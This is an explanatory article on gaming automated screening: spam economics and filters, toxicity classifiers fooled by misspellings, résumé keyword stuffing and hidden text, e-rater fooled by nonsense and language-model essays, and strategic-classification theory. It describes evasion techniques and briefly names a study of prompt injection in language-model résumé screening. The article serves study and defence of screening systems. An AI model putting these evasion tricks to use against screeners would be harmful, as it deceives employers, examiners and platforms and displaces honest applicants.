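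In 26 days Storm sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages, which led to 28 sales worth $2,731.88. That is one sale per 12.4 million messages and about $8 in revenue per million. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages. Since the pharmacy would probably have kept about half of the revenue, Kanich and colleagues concluded that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to break even. They suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves and so avoided paying for delivery. Across the whole botnet, the campaign might have brought in $7,000 a day, but the researchers warned against generalizing from 28 sales in a single campaign.

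Other figures suggest that spammers' profit margins are thin. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote *Spamalytics*, later presented a breakdown of the spam business in which costs took up almost 84% of revenue (Savage, 2013). On those figures, a rise of about a fifth in costs would eliminate the profit.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. Even small reductions in spam were therefore worth a lot of effort, and mail providers could afford work that a single employer screening applications can't.

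### Cutting off the payments

If spammers can barely cover their costs, it makes sense to look for the resource that is hardest for them to replace. Savage and his colleagues did this in Click Trajectories (2011). They bought medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software from sites advertised in spam, and traced the web addresses, servers and banks behind each purchase. Spammers could replace a web address for less than a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies. But only three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods, and a merchant needed days or weeks to set up an account with a new bank.

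Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) called these banks an important bottleneck but doubted that closing it would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and a lot of spam did not sell anything directly.

A test came soon afterwards, when brand owners began making undercover purchases and complaining to the card companies, which put pressure on the banks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years and recorded what happened after each merchant account went out of use. Their next purchase went through the same bank 36% of the time if there had been no complaint, and about 10% of the time if there had been one. Moving to another bank was expensive because the old one could keep part of the merchant's past revenue, often more than $1 million.

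The pirated software trade suffered most. A software company pursued every new account, and by late 2011 sellers were announcing that they had closed. After complaints, 38% of software accounts had no successor that the researchers could buy through, compared with 18% of accounts without complaints. Pharmacies mostly survived by changing banks. Their failure rate was a little lower after complaints, 13% compared with 18%, though there were only 32 such accounts. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out undercover buyers. This drove away real customers too, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other merchants stopped selling the products of whichever company had complained.

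### Checking the sender

Mail providers raised spammers' costs at an earlier stage by keeping track of senders. Blacklists record the network addresses of computers that have sent spam, so a provider can refuse mail from those computers without reading it. When Kanich and colleagues checked one blacklist against more than 40,000 of Storm's computers, 81% appeared on it at some point. Computers that were listed only after they received their orders were typically added within an hour and a half.

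Reputation works only if spammers cannot use someone else's, a problem search engines also had with links. E-mail was particularly vulnerable because its original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards address this. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner request how to handle messages that fail.

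In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines bulk senders as those who send 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. They must also make it easy to unsubscribe. Amazon Web Services (2023) advises its customers to keep spam complaints below 0.3%, which is fewer than 15 a day for someone who sends 5,000 messages. Google tightened its enforcement in November 2025 and now rejects some mail that breaks the rules.

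Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that an earlier, weaker rule reduced the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. For the 2024 rules, tech360.tv reports Google's figures of a further 65% drop and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages. These numbers do not measure spam, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate mail from it. But each complaint then counts against that domain, and once its reputation is ruined, the spammer has to start again with a new one that nobody trusts yet.

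When content filters are the only defense, spammers can respond by rewording their messages, which costs almost nothing, and software can insert the new wording into every message. Defenses that force spammers to get a new bank account, a trusted domain or more infected computers cost them money each time, and a business that earns $8 per million messages has little to spare. Neither approach ended spam. Kanich and colleagues describe how blacklists drove spammers to build botnets, and how content filters drove them to vary their messages and send even more of them. Content filters still help, since they reduce the number of people who see each message and so raise the cost of each sale.

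### Toxic comments and coded words

In content moderation the sender usually isn't selling anything, so platforms have no payment to cut off and have had to rely more on judging the content. In 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw released Perspective, a service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Within weeks, Hosseini and colleagues showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that slightly misspelling an insult, in a way a human reader would hardly notice, reduced one comment's score from 84% to 20%. Perspective also wrongly gave high scores to comments that said someone was not an idiot.

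In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. Each did well only on data like its training data, and altered spelling or harmless extra words could mislead all of them. Adding harmless words was a form of the good-word attack, which Lowd and Meek had described for email 13 years earlier. Training on altered examples helped but did not solve the problem.

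These classifiers' reliance on single words harmed innocent people. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that a toxicity model gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". Such words appeared often in the abusive comments the model had learned from, so it treated them as signs of abuse, much as Graham's filter treated the code for bright red as a sign of spam. Adding harmless examples with the same words to the training data reduced the error.

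Users also invent vocabulary. After Instagram restricted certain hashtags that promoted eating disorders, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) found that users had switched to variant spellings, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the variants attracted more participation and contained more material about self-harm than posts with the original tags. The most committed users may have been pushed together by the restrictions, but the study could not show that the restrictions caused the change.

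Many people who use coded words are not breaking any rule. Some TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" because they believe software will otherwise hide their posts, including posts about grief or prevention. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed TikTok creators who used such language because they found the platform's moderation unpredictable and unfair. A platform that adds "unalive" to its list of suspicious words would therefore flag many of the people it had already treated badly. A misspelled drug name in an e-mail is much safer to block, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to write it.

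### Language models as moderators

A language model can apply a written policy to a whole post, so a platform can change its rules without collecting thousands of new examples. The model can also recognize many misspellings that defeated the classifiers of 2017, but it still has trouble with altered language. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nine American and Chinese models on abusive Chinese text in which writers had replaced characters with others that looked or sounded similar. The models detected the altered text less well than the original. When given a few altered examples to learn from, some models overcorrected and flagged a lot of ordinary Chinese as toxic, whereas Lowd and Meek's filters had recovered after retraining with little loss of accuracy.

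Models also differ in what they classify as hateful. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people to seven systems, including general-purpose language models and specialized moderation services. Identical sentences received very different scores, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. Whether a platform removes a post might therefore depend on which system it uses. The sentences followed templates, so the study doesn't measure how often the systems would differ on real posts.

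The strongest argument for using language models is their lower cost. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) compared six models with human reviewers at deciding which of 1,500 videos advertisers would want to avoid, an easier decision than whether to remove a post. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the human reviewers scored 0.98 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.91. The human reviewers cost $974 and the model cost $56. At those rates, screening a million videos would cost about $650,000 with people and $37,000 with the model. The researchers worked for Zefr, which sells this kind of screening, and they recommended combining models with human reviewers.

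Even the cheaper rate is expensive for a platform with hundreds of millions of new posts a day. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons about a policy the platform supplies. OpenAI acknowledged that this reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to every post, and that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate. A platform can use a cheap classifier first and send only doubtful posts to a language model, but then a post that fools the classifier never reaches the model. All of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but they would need to make very few because platforms moderate so many posts. Meta said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in every ten removals may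 have been mistakes, which would come to hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day.

### Why mail was easier

Mail providers had a great advantage in their users' labels, because spam is roughly whatever recipients don't want, and the recipients themselves press the spam button. *The Economics of Spam* (Conversable Economist, 2012) explains that filters improve when many people label the same message. Platforms also receive user reports, but people report opinions they dislike, and the platform has to judge posts by its own rules. Employers get much poorer labels. They find out months later how well the people they hire do the job, and almost never learn how rejected applicants would have done. Funders may wait years to see what a project achieves, and they also learn little about the projects they turn down.

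The volume of mail also helped spam filters. A spammer has to send nearly the same message to millions of people, so the first recipients can protect the rest by marking it as spam. Reiley and Rao argue in a 2012 working paper that economies of scale in blocking spam helped concentrate e-mail among a few large providers, which gave each of them still more data. Large social platforms have comparable volume, though they may see few examples of new slang at first. The "la Caixa" Foundation receives only hundreds of proposals a year, far too few to retrain a filter every week. Even a large employer sees most résumés only once or twice, and nobody marks the ones that try to game the screening.

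Most mistakes in mail filtering do little harm. A missed spam message wastes about a second of the reader's time. Blocking a real message is ten times worse by Graham's estimate, and he biased his filter against it. But the recipient can often find the message in a spam folder, and the sender can try again or call. A wrongly removed post may be restored on appeal, but usually after the conversation has moved on. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software was involved and has nobody to appeal to. Funders handle fewer cases, so they can use human checks like those at the "la Caixa" Foundation.

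Small fees would also deter applicants much less than spammers. A fee of one cent per message would have cost the senders of the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign almost $3.5 million, for sales of about $2,700. Someone applying for a job that pays $50,000 a year would barely notice a $10 fee.

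## Résumé software and essay-scoring machines before language models

Employers and testing companies have to judge each person from one or two documents, whereas mail providers can learn from millions of copies of the same message. Long before language models, both employers and testing companies gave part of this work to software that measured simple features of a text. Some people learned to include those features in their writing, but the software also misjudged people who had not tried to influence it.

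### Keywords and knock-out filters

An applicant tracking system stores job applications and follows them through the hiring process. Employers adopted these systems as online applications multiplied. According to *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, the average job posting drew almost 120 applicants in the early 2010s. By the end of the decade, a corporate job drew about 250, and companies typically interviewed four to six applicants.

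After parsing the résumés, the software applied any knock-out filters the employer had set. These removed applicants who lacked a required licence, for example, or had a criminal record. The software then ranked the remaining applicants by features such as years of experience and keywords from the job description.

The simplest systems looked for exact words. Suppose an advertisement lists ten skills and an applicant has seven of them, but describes three of those seven in different words. The software finds four and calculates a 40% match. If the applicant copies all ten phrases from the advertisement, the match rises to 100%. Both scores differ from the true figure of 70% by 30 percentage points.

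Copying the job advertisement's wording became standard careers advice. Some applicants pasted the whole job description into their résumé in white type. The software found every keyword, while a recruiter saw blank space in the original file but could see the pasted advertisement in the extracted text. The available counts of hidden text in résumés go back only to 2019, so it is unclear how common the trick was before then.

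Adding keywords doesn't help an applicant pass a knock-out filter that checks something else. If the software rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months between jobs, an applicant who was out of work from February to November 2018 fails, whatever skills the résumé lists. Giving only the years of each job would hide the gap. But an applicant without a work permit can't reword the answer to a yes-or-no question about it, and must either lie or be rejected.

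### Qualified people whom the filters removed

Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. Of these, 63% said their company used a recruitment management system, which works alongside the applicant tracking system and can score and filter candidates. Among those users, 88% said their hiring process filtered out high-skilled candidates who could do the job but did not match the exact criteria, and 94% said the same of middle-skilled candidates.

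These are percentages of executives, not applicants, and more than a quarter of the executives answered only "sometimes". An executive whose software rejected one good candidate a year could truthfully have said yes. Fuller and colleagues did not track how rejected applicants performed elsewhere, so the survey shows that employers widely believed their filters made mistakes, but not how many.

In the survey, 48% of the companies that used the software to filter or rank candidates filtered out middle-skilled candidates with an employment gap of more than six months. The software could not identify the reason for the gap, such as a difficult pregnancy, a sick relative or a military spouse's move. The lists of requirements were also unreliable. For middle-skilled jobs, 72% of employers reused an old posting or changed it only slightly, so requirements piled up over the years. And 47% of the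 executives said that half or fewer of the middle-skilled people they hired had met every requirement in the posting, so a filter that enforced the whole list would have rejected many of the people these companies hired.

A qualified applicant who copies a phrase from the advertisement into a résumé may only be correcting the software's mistake, like the clerk who changed "spreadsheets" to "Excel". Keyword software can't distinguish that applicant from an unqualified one who copies the same phrase.

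### Does software reject 75% of résumés unread?

Careers websites often state that software rejects 75% of résumés before anyone reads them. HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants—People Are* traces the figure through a 2019 CNBC article to Preptel, a company that sold job-search services. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) had already said the figure "probably" came from a Preptel study.

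The résumé rejection figure may never have come from a study. The Interview Guys' *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth* credits Christine Assaf, a career consultant, with tracing it to a 2012 sales pitch by Preptel. The company sold help with getting past the software, so it had an obvious reason to make the software sound frightening. It went out of business in 2013 without publishing a method.

The evidence for the opposite view is also thin. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder, interviewed 25 American recruiters and human resources staff, and 23 of them (92%) said their systems did not automatically reject résumés because of formatting or content. In *Hidden Workers*, 78% of the business leaders estimated that filtering eliminated at least half of middle-skilled candidates. Both results could be right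 if most automatic rejections came from filters that employers had set for things like work permits, but Enhancv's sample is tiny and the business leaders were guessing. The 75% figure has no known evidence behind it, and nobody has a reliable number to replace it. The true share must vary a lot between employers, because each one chooses its own filters.

### How e-rater scored an essay

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, was open about its reliance on proxies. Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that Page called the quality he wanted to assess a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". A computer could not judge whether a student chose words well, but it could count how many of the student's words were missing from a list of common words.

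The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE entrance exam for graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999 (Attali and Burstein, 2006, *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*). E-rater measures about a dozen features, including errors in grammar and punctuation, average word length and how rare the words are. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. ETS chose the weights by linear regression, so that the totals came as close as possible to the scores people had given to a large set of essays.

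Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, define two features whose names suggest more than they measure. "Organization" is the logarithm of the number of discourse units, the parts into which e-rater divides an essay. "Development" is the logarithm of their average length. Adding them gives

log(number of units) + log(average length of a unit) = log(length of the essay)

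If the two features had equal weights, their sum would measure only length. An essay of ten units with 50 words each would get the same total as one of five units with 100 words each. Doubling the length would add log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of content. Each additional word would add less than the one before, as in the BM25 formula for web search, but here the total would have no upper limit.

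On ordinary essays, e-rater's scores matched a human rater's about as closely as a second human's did. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes a comparison covering 252 GRE essay topics. When test-takers argued for a position on an issue, the correlation between two human raters' scores was 0.74, and the correlation between e-rater's scores and a human rater's was 0.79. When they analysed someone else's argument, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.76, respectively.

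### ETS invites people to fool its software

ETS had tested an earlier version of e-rater against writers who were trying to mislead it. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), 27 people, among them linguists, students and writing assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays on four GRE topics. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked each writer for some essays that would score higher than they deserved and some that would score lower. Two trained readers then scored every essay without knowing what the writer had intended.

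Of the 30 essays that writers expected e-rater to overrate, 26 got a higher score from e-rater than from human readers. The difference was at least one point on the six-point scale for 20 essays, and at least three points for three of those. The most effective trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Other essays combined rambling or faulty logic with relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

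Lowering a score was harder, and only 10 of 24 attempts worked. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), notes that the underrated essays contained subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. A good writer might use either without intending to lower the score.

On these essays, e-rater's scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 with each of the two readers' scores, while the readers' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. The low correlation with e-rater was therefore not simply because the essays were hard to judge. ETS added filters for repetition and off-topic essays, and began using e-rater alongside a human rater on the real GRE in 2008. As of 2020, ETS averaged the two scores if they were close. Otherwise, it brought in a second person and ignored e-rater's score. Virginia Tech has a similar arrangement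 for its essay reader.

### Nonsense with top marks

In 2014 Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator to test a claim by defenders of essay-scoring software that experts might fool it but students could not. The generator takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The team built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. All four scoring programs the team could access gave its essays high scores.

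Perelman paid to submit BABEL essays to ETS's practice website, where only e-rater scored them. His project page, *BABEL Generator*, lists 38 scores. Sixteen essays received the top score of 6, 18 received a 5 and four received a 4. All the essays were meaningless, so length explains much of the difference in their scores. Of the 21 essays with at least 950 words, 14 got a 6, compared with two of the 17 shorter ones. All four essays that got a 4 had fewer than 560 words.

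The experiment showed that e-rater's half of the GRE essay score did not depend on whether an essay made sense. It did not show that nonsense could earn a high score on the real GRE, because a human rater would have caught any of these essays.

### ETS's detector

ETS researchers replied with *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for five writing tasks from three exams, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on most tasks, but the researchers acknowledged that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

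They then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from real ones, using the same features that e-rater measured. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held out from training, about half of them from BABEL. The task was easy because the BABEL essays used words so rare that the two groups did not overlap on that feature. E-rater had treated rare words as a sign of quality however many there were, but the classifier could learn that students never use so many.

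A detector also has to avoid flagging honest test-takers. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 real exam essays, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (Their abstract gives 76, the count for just one of the five tasks.) Human raters had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. The detector therefore did almost no harm, but it also found few suspect essays, and its perfect accuracy applies only to text from one generator. Cahill and colleagues noted that essays with a little nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to identify.

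### Could a student use the trick?

Perelman answered in 2020 that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. But students could learn to write longer essays and memorize impressive words, and the detector would almost certainly miss that. ETS had some evidence that such tactics do little to raise scores. In a 2014 study, Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objected that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

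Results from real exams suggest that coaching affects machine scores. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali of ETS reported in 2012 that e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be the reason, because students there memorized long, well-written passages that were not quite on topic. Perelman proposed another possible reason, that e-rater missed many errors in the use of "a" and "the".

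His point about exams still holds where supervisors can keep students from using other software. But people write cover letters, personal statements and grant proposals at home, where they can use a language model, and its text makes sense. Zhong and colleagues had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE topics, and gave them to e-rater and to human raters who did not know that AI had written them. These are the average scores for four of the models:

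| Model | Human raters | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 |

E-rater gave respectable scores to the early Llama model's poor essays, much as it had to BABEL's. It also inflated the better models' scores, but by less, because human raters thought those essays were fairly good too. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do even better with human raters. A detector that looks for bizarre vocabulary is unlikely to catch them.

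ETS now accepts that AI has weakened proxies such as polished language. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026) explains that polished language used to be a sign of good reasoning because the same person had produced both, and says the problem mainly affects unsupervised writing. Hao recommends giving more weight to evidence and argument, and screening for AI text where the rules forbid it. Giving argument more weight would help e-rater recognize a shallow essay, but it would not show whether the applicant or a language model had thought of the argument.

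### Mistakes in both directions

Résumé filters and e-rater could each be too strict or too generous, although résumé filters are better known for the first mistake and e-rater for the second. An unqualified applicant could rise in a keyword ranking by copying the advertisement. E-rater gave African American test-takers lower scores than human raters did, and Perelman suspected that it was penalizing verb forms that are correct in their dialect. On the GRE, a person also read every essay and could expose a large error in either direction. Résumé filters usually lacked this safeguard, and nobody read the résumé of an applicant whom a knock-out filter had removed.

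E-rater's good results on ordinary essays showed little about how easily people could fool it. Perelman compares its proxies to a house full of books, whose owner is probably well read, though interior decorators also buy books by the foot. E-rater closely matched human raters on thousands of GRE essays, but that match depended on most test-takers not tailoring their essays to it. Testing it on more such essays would only have confirmed that the proxies worked. ETS learned how much the tailoring mattered only when it asked 27 people to try to fool e-rater.

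## What economic and mathematical models predict

E-rater's scores matched human scores well until writers aimed at the features it measured. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". The law doesn't predict how much accuracy a measure will lose or whether its operator can limit the loss. Mathematical models can predict both, but only with assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score and who knows the scoring rule.

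### A spam filter that expects tampering

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier first trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has tampered with. Adversary then disguises each spam message at the lowest possible cost, or leaves it alone if the disguise would cost more than it earns. Finally, Classifier builds a new filter that allows for the disguises. Each player knows the other's costs and benefits, and Adversary also knows the weight of every word in the first filter.

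In the simplest version, Adversary could only add words. It lost 1 point for each word it added and gained 20 for each spam message that got through, so adding up to about 20 words to a message was worthwhile. Classifier gained 1 point for every message it sorted correctly, lost 1 for each spam message it missed and lost 10 for each legitimate message it blocked. The researchers ran the game on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The original filter missed 94 of the spam messages before Adversary added words and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed only 93, because it worked backwards from each message to the original spam that Adversary might have altered.

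The new filter recovered so well because it was built with exact knowledge of what Adversary would do. When the two players kept taking turns, their strategies never settled. Once Adversary had added certain words to its spam, the filter learned to treat them as suspicious, so Adversary dropped them. The filter then learned to treat them as innocent, which made them useful to Adversary again. An employer who retrains a screening model each year on last year's applications could repeat this cycle with fashionable phrases.

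### Applicants who can see the rule

Unlike a spammer, an applicant may deserve to get through. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models screening as a game in which both sides can win, as when a good college admits a good student. A player called Jury publishes its rule first, and the other player, Contestant, then decides how to alter the application. Both know what alterations cost. Contestant maximizes the benefit of acceptance minus that cost, while Jury maximizes the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by what they were like before they altered anything. In the paper's example, the number of books in a family's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chances.

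Since Jury can predict how people will respond, it can allow for gaming in advance. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, an honest application gets a score equal to its quality, and an employer wants to accept everyone whose quality is 0.6 or above. Passing is worth 1 to the applicant, and raising the score costs c per unit. No applicant will spend more than 1 to pass, so none will raise a score by more than 1/c.

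If c is 10, applicants can afford to add up to 0.1. A cut-off of 0.6 would therefore let in everyone from 0.5 upwards. The employer can correct for this by moving the cut-off to 0.7. An applicant at 0.6 can just afford the missing 0.1 (assume that people who break even go ahead). An applicant at 0.59 would need 0.11, which costs 1.1, and gives up. In general:

corrected cut-off = 0.6 + 1/c

Many of the scores are now false, but the employer still makes no mistakes. The table shows what happens as gaming gets easier, assuming applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

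| Cost per unit (c) | Corrected cut-off | Lowest quality that passes | Qualified applicants who must inflate their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1 (off the scale) | 0.5, with a cut-off of 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6 (off the scale) | 0, with a cut-off of 1 | 100% |

An employer that keeps adjusting its cut-off would see no decline in the quality of the people it selects until the cost of gaming fell below 2.5, although more and more honest applicants would have had to start gaming by then. Below 2.5, the employer would need a cut-off above the top of the scale. The strictest cut-off it can set is a perfect score, which an applicant of quality 0.5 can reach at a cost of 2 and everyone can reach at a cost of 1.

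Hardt and colleagues showed that Jury can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples when costs have a fairly simple structure, as with books, where going from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when the spammers gamed only a little and the cost estimates were rough.

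### When rewriting is almost free

The cut-off formula assumes that a given change takes everyone the same effort and that a bigger change takes more. This roughly fits people who pad a résumé by hand, since each extra sentence takes time. It fits poorly when they use a chatbot, because a complete rewrite takes hardly more effort than a light edit.

The damage depends on what the rewrite does to the scores. If it adds 0.1 to everyone's score, the employer can raise the cut-off by 0.1 and lose nothing, and an employer that interviews the top 50 doesn't need to change anything. If it brings everyone to about 0.9 regardless of quality, no cut-off will separate strong applicants from weak ones. The first case is also the simplest explanation of saturation, in which a tactic loses its advantage as competitors adopt it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed saturation in *Prompt Injection in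 Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*.

Some parts of an application are still hard to change. A chatbot can rephrase a job history in seconds but can't supply a nursing licence. An employer who expects gaming should therefore give less weight to whatever is easy to change, even if it predicted quality well in old data. With keyword software, the employer could do this by lowering a term's numerical weight. A language model bases one score on both the licence and the phrasing, so the employer can instruct it to ignore polish but can't be sure that it does.

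### Who pays for a stricter gate

At a cut-off of 0.7, a qualified applicant at 0.65 must spend 0.5 on inflating the score or be turned away. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli, Miller and colleagues define the "social burden" as the average amount that qualified people must spend to be accepted. In the worked example, it is 0.125 when c is 10, 0.25 when c is 5 and 0.5 when c is 2.5. They proved that if an institution becomes more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming, it also increases this burden.

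An employer could choose any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7, and Milli and colleagues argue that the most accurate one is often not the best. For example, an aid agency that uses software to find disaster victims shouldn't make it very hard for them to prove their need, but it also needs to avoid wasting supplies on people who don't need them. The proof assumes that looking more qualified always takes more effort or money, which is again doubtful for chatbots. But experiments also show harm to honest people. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to resist gaming can wrongly reject people who might otherwise never have gamed, who must then either start gaming or accept the rejection.

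The burden also falls unevenly. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied two groups with different costs and an employer that must use one cut-off for both. Suppose group A has access to career coaches and pays 10 per unit to raise its scores, while group B pays 20. The right cut-off is 0.7 for group A and 0.65 for group B. If the employer chooses 0.7, it wrongly rejects people in group B whose quality is between 0.6 and 0.65. If it chooses 0.65, it wrongly accepts people in group A whose quality is between 0.55 and 0.6. A cut-off in between produces both errors. Hu and colleagues proved that the errors always favour the group with lower costs.

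Hu and colleagues found that helping group B can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the employer has been using a cutoff of 0.65 and a charity halves group B's costs to 10. The employer can now raise the cutoff to 0.7 and judge everyone correctly. A group B applicant at 0.66, who used to pass without spending anything, now has to spend 0.4. One at 0.62 used to spend 0.6 and now spends 0.8, even with the help. Members of group A either pay more or no longer get in, so only the employer is better off.

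A free chatbot gives similar help to people who can't afford a coach. It can also correct an older unfairness by removing grammatical errors at almost no cost. Milli and colleagues describe a system that treats such errors as a sign of carelessness and so underrates non-native speakers, who make them for other reasons. But applicants don't all benefit equally. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), eleven models wrote applications for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models evaluated them. When strong and weak candidates used different writing models, the choice of model alone displaced up to about two of every 25 strong candidates.

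### Rules that reward real effort

Studying for a test is a useful way to raise a score, but those models treat every attempt to raise a score as waste. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can make useful effort more rewarding than gaming.

In one example, a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both grades. An hour spent on ways to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour spent looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework. Gaming therefore raises either grade alone faster than studying does. But matching an hour of studying on both grades would take 40 minutes of each kind of gaming, or 80 minutes in total. If the teacher weights the two grades properly, studying is the better choice.

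If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each grade, a student could get the same grades with 40 minutes of gaming the grading. A sensible student would then never study under any rule that rewards higher grades. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any such rule can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the grades can too.

Asking for both a résumé and a cover letter could give employers some protection against embellishment when applicants had to embellish each one separately, but a chatbot can now improve both at once. Suppose an hour of learning a skill adds 2 points to each document's score, and an hour with a chatbot adds 3 points to each. Forty minutes with the chatbot then raises both scores as much as an hour of learning, and no weighting of the two documents can make learning the faster way to raise the total. Asking for a personal statement as well wouldn't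 help, because the chatbot can improve that too. A supervised test would help if nobody could cheat on it, because only learning would raise that score.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort adds to each score. An employer using a language model rarely knows this, since the effect of a phrase depends on everything around it. Applicants often don't know either, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds this complication to the theory. Applicants' options also depend on how much time they have. A student choosing courses can respond to what employers reward, but someone with an application due on Friday only has time to rewrite it.

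### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a task that produces nothing useful can still carry information. It works as a signal if weaker candidates find it harder. Suppose a tailored cover letter takes a strong candidate one hour and a weak one four hours, because the weak candidate has to search for relevant experience. If the better chance of an interview is worth three hours of work, only the strong candidate writes the letter. The employer then learns something from the letter's existence, whatever it says. If a chatbot lets both candidates produce the letter in five minutes, both will send one and the employer learns nothing from it.

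Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated a model of this kind for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal and a price. They used data from before chatbots became common, then simulated the same market with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages offset the loss from hiring weaker workers.

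The simulation assumes that chatbots make written proposals completely uninformative and that employers find nothing to replace them. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that on a large online labour platform, the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by about half and employers turned to work histories instead. The wage result may also not apply to ordinary jobs, where applicants rarely compete on the wage they ask for.

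### Skill at gaming

If better candidates always find it cheaper to raise their scores, gaming doesn't have to destroy any information. Everyone inflates, but the best candidates inflate most and the order stays the same. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, examined what happens when some people are simply better at gaming than others. In their model, a person's score is

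x = η + mβγ

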